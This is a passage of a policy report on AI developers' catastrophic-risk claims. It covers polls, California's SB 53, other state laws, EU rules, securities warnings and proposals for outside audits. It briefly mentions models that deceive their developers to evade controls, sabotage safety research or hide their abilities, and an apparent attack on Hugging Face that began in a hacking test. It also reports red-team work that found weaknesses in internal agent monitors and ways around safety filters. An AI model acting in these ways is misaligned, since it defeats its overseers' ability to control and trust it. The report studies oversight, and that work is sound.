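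The items differed in much more than the speaker, and the groups were small. Even if every item had affected 40% of viewers, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of ten such groups by about 21 points, more than half of the observed gap. Another experiment, on AI's environmental effects, found little difference between a scientist and a journalist delivering the message, but neither speaker was selling AI.

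Researchers could run a better test by showing several thousand people the same warning, attributed at random to an AI company's chief executive, a university professor or a government laboratory, and then doing the same with a reassurance. If people believed the executive's warning as readily as the professor's but discounted the executive's reassurance, they would be treating the warning as a statement against interest. If they discounted both, general hostility to the company would be a better explanation. No published experiment seems to have done this.

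### Wording, timing and use

Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In 2023, 82% of people didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. But when Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee it, the most popular answer was the technology industry. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress, with a margin of error of 3 points. People could reject executives outright in the 2023 survey, but the Fox question made them choose between executives and politicians. In the May 2026 survey, 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

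Survey answers also depend on whether the question names specific companies. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI. Respondents had less confidence in each company the survey named, and the least in Facebook.

The September polls came at an unusual time. Public First began its interviews the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was still in the news. Reuters/Ipsos has asked the same question since March, and the share of Americans who think AI is bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August poll was about the same size as September's, the increase could easily be due to chance.

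American results don't transfer well to other countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

People also keep using products whose makers they distrust. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Among Britons, daily users were the only group in which more people liked AI companies (41%) than disliked them (34%), while 76% of non-users viewed them unfavourably. Experience may win people over, or people who already like the companies may be more willing to use their products. Comparisons between countries show a different pattern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries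 with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Whether people use a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they believe the company's claims about catastrophic risk. They can judge an email it writes without trusting the company, and refusing to use the chatbot wouldn't protect them if another copy of the model attacked a hospital.

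## Law and independent audits: what regulators can use besides a company's word

People who doubt an AI developer's claims about catastrophic risk usually can't check them, but a government can demand the evidence and penalize false claims. American states have long had general laws against deceiving consumers. Since 1 January 2026, California has also had a law specifically covering what AI developers tell people about catastrophic risks.

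### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500m. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The act therefore doesn't cover claims about bias or teenagers' mental health.

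| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed yearly, with important changes published and justified within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | The public | By the day of release |
| A summary of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
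| A report of any "critical safety incident" | The same office | Within 15 days (24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger) |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may learn things that the public doesn't.

Under California's law, most kinds of critical safety incident count only if somebody was harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. Late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.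 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls on California to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official reports. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest errors based on good evidence, but it might not protect an executive who sincerely calls a model safe without having tested it. A true statement can also break the law if it misleads by leaving out facts, but the state would have to show that those facts mattered.

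Only California's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1m per violation. If a misleading reassurance brought in $30m of extra sales, a single $1m fine wouldn't deter a company even if it was certain to be caught. But the total would depend on how a court counted violations. New Mexico's maximum was only $5,000 per violation, but the jury counted 75,000 violations by Meta, for a total of $375m. California would need to prove 375 violations to reach the same amount. A developer may fear the lawsuit itself more than the fine, because it could have to hand over internal records. The act helps by requiring companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

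The maximum fine was $10m until late amendments to the bill changed it, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protection.

Whistleblower protection matters because the state can rarely tell a lie from an honest error without help from someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not prevent them from reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to address the problem. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also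 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors every quarter on the reports it receives.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for protection. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed that a safeguard wasn't running might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not necessarily a danger that broke no law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist.

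### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The framework required extra safeguards for such models in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. Midas saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

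OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. Midas pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working alone. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and disagreed.

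The act has a good-faith exception for a developer's statements, but none for a large developer's failure to comply with its framework, which the act penalises separately. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company could have broken the law without misleading anyone on purpose.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of December 2026, no outcome seems to be public, and California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53.

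Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, thought the possible breach especially embarrassing because the act requires so little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A company that expects to be penalized for breaking promises can protect itself by making weaker ones. Calvin accuses Anthropic of something similar. In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin wrote that Anthropic was the first developer to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy. The framework, he wrote, had nothing binding on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

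So far, officials have relied at least as much on older laws and agreements. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims, and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In August, several states sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)).

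California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then opened his own investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). As part of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI had already made a binding agreement with him that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta can enforce those commitments, and OpenAI can't change them by itself.

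### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exception almost word for word. The text, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is slightly stricter about frameworks, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while SB 53 requires them only to describe how they approach it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, down from $10m and $30m in the version the legislature first passed.

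Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first American state to require yearly outside audits. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
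| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force in December 2026, and it may not last in its present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes how President Trump's December 2025 order, which discouraged states from regulating AI, threatens SB 53. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also have overridden significant parts of state law.

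The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $10bn in revenue, the limit would be $300m. Even if regulators caught only one false statement in five, the expected penalty at that limit would be $60m, twice the gain from the misleading reassurance in the earlier example. But these fines apply to misleading information that a company gives the European Commission, not to what it says in interviews.

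The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. SB 53 gives California neither power. As with Cruise's permits, the power to restrict or withdraw a model could matter more to a company than the size of the fines. The act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its timetable allows the Commission to start fining them in August 2026. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any fines yet.

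Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories submit a report on each of their most powerful models. *LawAI Research Notes II*, a memo comparing the code with American bills, emphasises that the report draws on independent evaluations and security reviews. The code also calls for information about how the developer has used the model internally. Charnock and colleagues object that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what this information should include, so two companies could comply with very different amounts of detail.

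### Warnings in securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Listing a risk therefore protects the company from claims that it hid the danger, and courts are less likely to find a hopeful forecast misleading if specific warnings accompany it.

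The general warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are weak evidence of what its managers believe, because managers with very different beliefs would include the same warnings. Suppose that a paragraph about losing control of a model would lower the value of a company's shares by $1m, and that leaving it out would expose the company to $2bn in claims if the danger occurred. Including the paragraph is worthwhile if the chance of the danger is above 1 in 2,000, so managers who put the chance at 20% and managers who put it at 0.1% would both include it.

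A company can lose this legal protection if the harm it warns about has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that people could misuse its users' data, although Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this warning, because presenting a past event as a possibility can mislead investors. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic would have taken a legal risk if it had warned only that its models "could" break into other organisations' systems after they had already done so.

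In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can also sue over a stated opinion if the company didn't hold it or misled them by omitting facts about its basis. A specific claim in an S-1, such as Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, is therefore better evidence than a general warning. Still, nobody outside the company has to verify the risk section before investors read it, whereas an independent accounting firm must audit the accounts.

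### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI developers to work more like financial audits. Auditors would check a developer's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers. At the second level, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors need more non-public information, cover risks across the company, and rely less on the company's statements. At the top two levels, which aren't yet feasible, auditors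 would take even less for granted.

Depending on the level and subject of the audit, auditors might need to see a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computers, and minutes of its decisions. They would also interview staff. An audit finding would expire when the facts it was based on changed, because a developer can alter a model or its filters within days of the auditor's visit.

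The developer would normally still hire the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the proposal would use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay, but call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they check. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to go further, because false reports there fell by about 80% under a system that included random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool and rechecks.

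Some of the people behind the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI models and would probably gain influence or business if it were adopted. This is a reason to have somebody else check the auditors, though it doesn't weaken the argument for outside checks.

Illinois has adopted only part of this. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the act, and then publish a summary and a redacted report. The state receives the full report. The developer chooses the auditor, who must be free of certain conflicts of interest. Much of the audit will concern whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

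The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would have the government license and oversee auditors, but developers would still choose among them (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outsiders employee-level access, and Altman promised it too. The six METR researchers now working inside Anthropic are an early test of this arrangement. Resident evaluators may come across a problem that nobody mentioned, such as a filter that has been off for eleven months, while auditors who work from requested documents learn mainly about what they thought to ask for.

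Shorter visits had already been useful. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let British and American government testers examine unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

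Two months of residence at one company is too little to judge the idea. The deepest access METR has described at OpenAI so far was temporary, a three-week test of its monitoring system. Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary, and no American state requires anything like it. SB 53 makes developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

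SB 53's whistleblower rules probably don't protect the METR researchers, because they are not Anthropic employees. They have to rely on their agreement with Anthropic and on METR's willingness to object publicly. Over time they may also adopt the assumptions of the Anthropic staff they work with. Rotating the researchers would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

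### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the companies these laws cover. If an audit cost $10m, it would equal about 2% of revenue for a developer just over the $500m revenue threshold and 0.1% for one with $10bn. The time audits take from a company's safety staff may be a greater burden, especially if several states want separate reports.

Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what auditors publish than to limit what they see. Companies already show confidential information to accountants, possible buyers and hackers they hire to test their security. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Charnock and colleagues would publish short summaries and send the details to regulators. Under either proposal, the public would have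 to trust someone else's reading of the evidence, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment.

The shortage of auditors is harder to get around. A version of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the new profession could grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. That requirement was later dropped. Illinois has given the profession about a year and a half. Job changes among the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to carry out SB 53, show how small the field is. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but strict waiting periods would shrink the supply of experts further.

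Laws can make auditors less dependent on a company's goodwill. The Illinois act entitles auditors to all the materials they need, so a developer can't lawfully shut them out after a harsh review. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can respond by hiring a different one the following year.

### Whether penalties make companies say less or test less

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the objection that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers would still have to publish risk assessments with each new model, but their executives could give fewer interviews, and their researchers could stop publishing early findings that might turn out to be wrong.

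Whether that would be a loss depends on which statements disappear. In an earlier example, a company called safe products safe 95% of the time and dangerous ones safe 80% of the time, so its reassurance lowered the probability of danger only from 10% to just under 9%. Suppose a penalty cuts those rates to 85% and 40%. The public hears fewer reassurances, but each one lowers the probability to about 5%, and the absence of one raises it to about 31%. If the penalty instead halves both original rates, the remaining reassurances are no more informative than before. The good-faith exception is meant to make reassurances fewer but more informative, by making false statements riskier than honest ones. It will work only if companies trust courts to recognise an honest mistake.

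Penalties could also discourage testing, since a company can't be punished for hiding a result it doesn't have. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A developer that took this advice too far might run fewer tests, or have its lawyers commission them so that the results stayed private. SB 53 makes this possible by letting each company decide in its own framework which tests to run.

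Under the act, a developer that released a model without looking for a danger, and then told the public there was none, would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. It could avoid this problem by saying nothing about the danger, unless its framework committed it to an assessment. Auditors would be more likely to find dangers the developer hadn't looked for if they could choose and run their own tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the Illinois audits will mainly check whether a company did what it had promised.
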